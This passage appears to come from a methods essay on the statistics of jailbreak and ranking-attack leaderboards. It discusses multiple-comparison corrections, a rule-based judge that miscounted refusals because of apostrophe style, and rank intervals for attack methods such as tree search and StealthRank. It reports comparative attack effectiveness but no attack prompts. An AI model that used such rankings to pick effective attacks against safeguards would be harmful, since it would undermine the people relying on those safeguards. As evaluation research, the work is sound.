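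### Fourteen differences without a correction

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven open models on 250 jailbreak prompts and found that 14 of the 21 pairs differed at the 5% level. They said they did not correct for multiple comparisons because they regarded the study as exploratory.

If the models were all equally vulnerable, 21 tests would produce about one false positive on average. Most of the 14 significant differences are therefore probably real, but this doesn't show which ones to doubt. A standard test on the published success rates finds the same 14, and nine remain significant after the Holm correction. Six of the nine are between Mistral-7B, at 62%, and each of the other models, which range from 17% to 31%. The tenth difference narrowly misses significance, with a p-value of 0.0046 against a threshold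 of 0.0042. All seven models received the same prompts, so a paired test might find some of the other five differences significant.

The choice of judge affects this order more than the correction does. With a language model as the judge, Mistral-7B was the most vulnerable and Llama-3.1-8B was among the least, at 18.4%. With a judge based on fixed rules, Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable, at 40.8%. Niloy and Rahaman traced part of this difference to punctuation. The refusal phrases in the rules had straight apostrophes, so the judge counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals as successful attacks because they had curly ones. Neither judge has been checked properly against human labels.

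### How to publish an order

A numbered list doesn't show this uncertainty. One way to show it is to give each attack a range of possible ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini compare every pair of models on the same items, apply the Holm correction to each model's comparisons, and count how many others each model is significantly better or worse than. If an attack in a list of ten is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than five, its possible ranks are 3 to 5.

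Arena uses a simpler rule for its "rank spread", based on whether the models' score intervals overlap. Neuhof and Benjamini compared this rule with their own method on Arena's votes for 45 models. The two methods gave the same range of ranks for about half of the models, and Neuhof and Benjamini's ranges were mostly wider for the rest. Under either method, the model listed second could have been anywhere from second to seventh.

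The table applies Arena's rule to the ten methods with the largest gains on Llama, leaving out the coffee-machine attack.

| Method | 95% interval for rank gain | Possible ranks among the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.157 to 0.200 | 1–2 |
| Content Improvement | 0.091 to 0.157 | 1–7 |
| Quotes | 0.090 to 0.120 | 2–7 |
| Citations | 0.083 to 0.114 | 2–7 |
| Statistics | 0.077 to 0.105 | 2–7 |
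| Authoritative | 0.073 to 0.094 | 2–7 |
| LLM Guidance | 0.060 to 0.105 | 2–8 |
| Single request | 0.043 to 0.064 | 7–9 |
| StealthRank | 0.012 to 0.051 | 8–10 |
| RAF | 0.016 to 0.036 | 9–10 |

The first two intervals meet at 0.157, which counts here as an overlap. Read this way, the leaderboard has a probable winner, six rewriting styles in no clear order, and three weak attacks. The groups aren't perfectly separate, because LLM Guidance overlaps with the single request, though the other five styles don't. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) treats exact ties similarly, giving each tied item all the ranks its group occupies. Arena's rule is crude here because it doesn't account for the pairing between methods or correct for the number of comparisons. A stricter version needs a record for every product, which Nimase and colleagues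 kept.

A leaderboard can also give the probability of each rank. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this by resampling the test data and counting how often each model gets each rank. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) suggests reporting the probability that one model in a pair is better than the other, or sorting models by the lower end of their intervals so that a high but noisy score doesn't rank first. Judging by the published intervals, the tree search would beat Content Improvement in about 99.7% of resamples on Llama and about 84% on GPT-4o-mini.

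It is easy to read too much into these probabilities, because resampling keeps any chance lead from the original data. If two attacks are equally good but one happened to lead by two standard errors, it will also lead in about 98% of the resamples. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, rank intervals made by resampling contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. The intervals based on Holm's correction contained them at least 98% of the time in both cases, so they are safer for deciding which attacks to list as tied.
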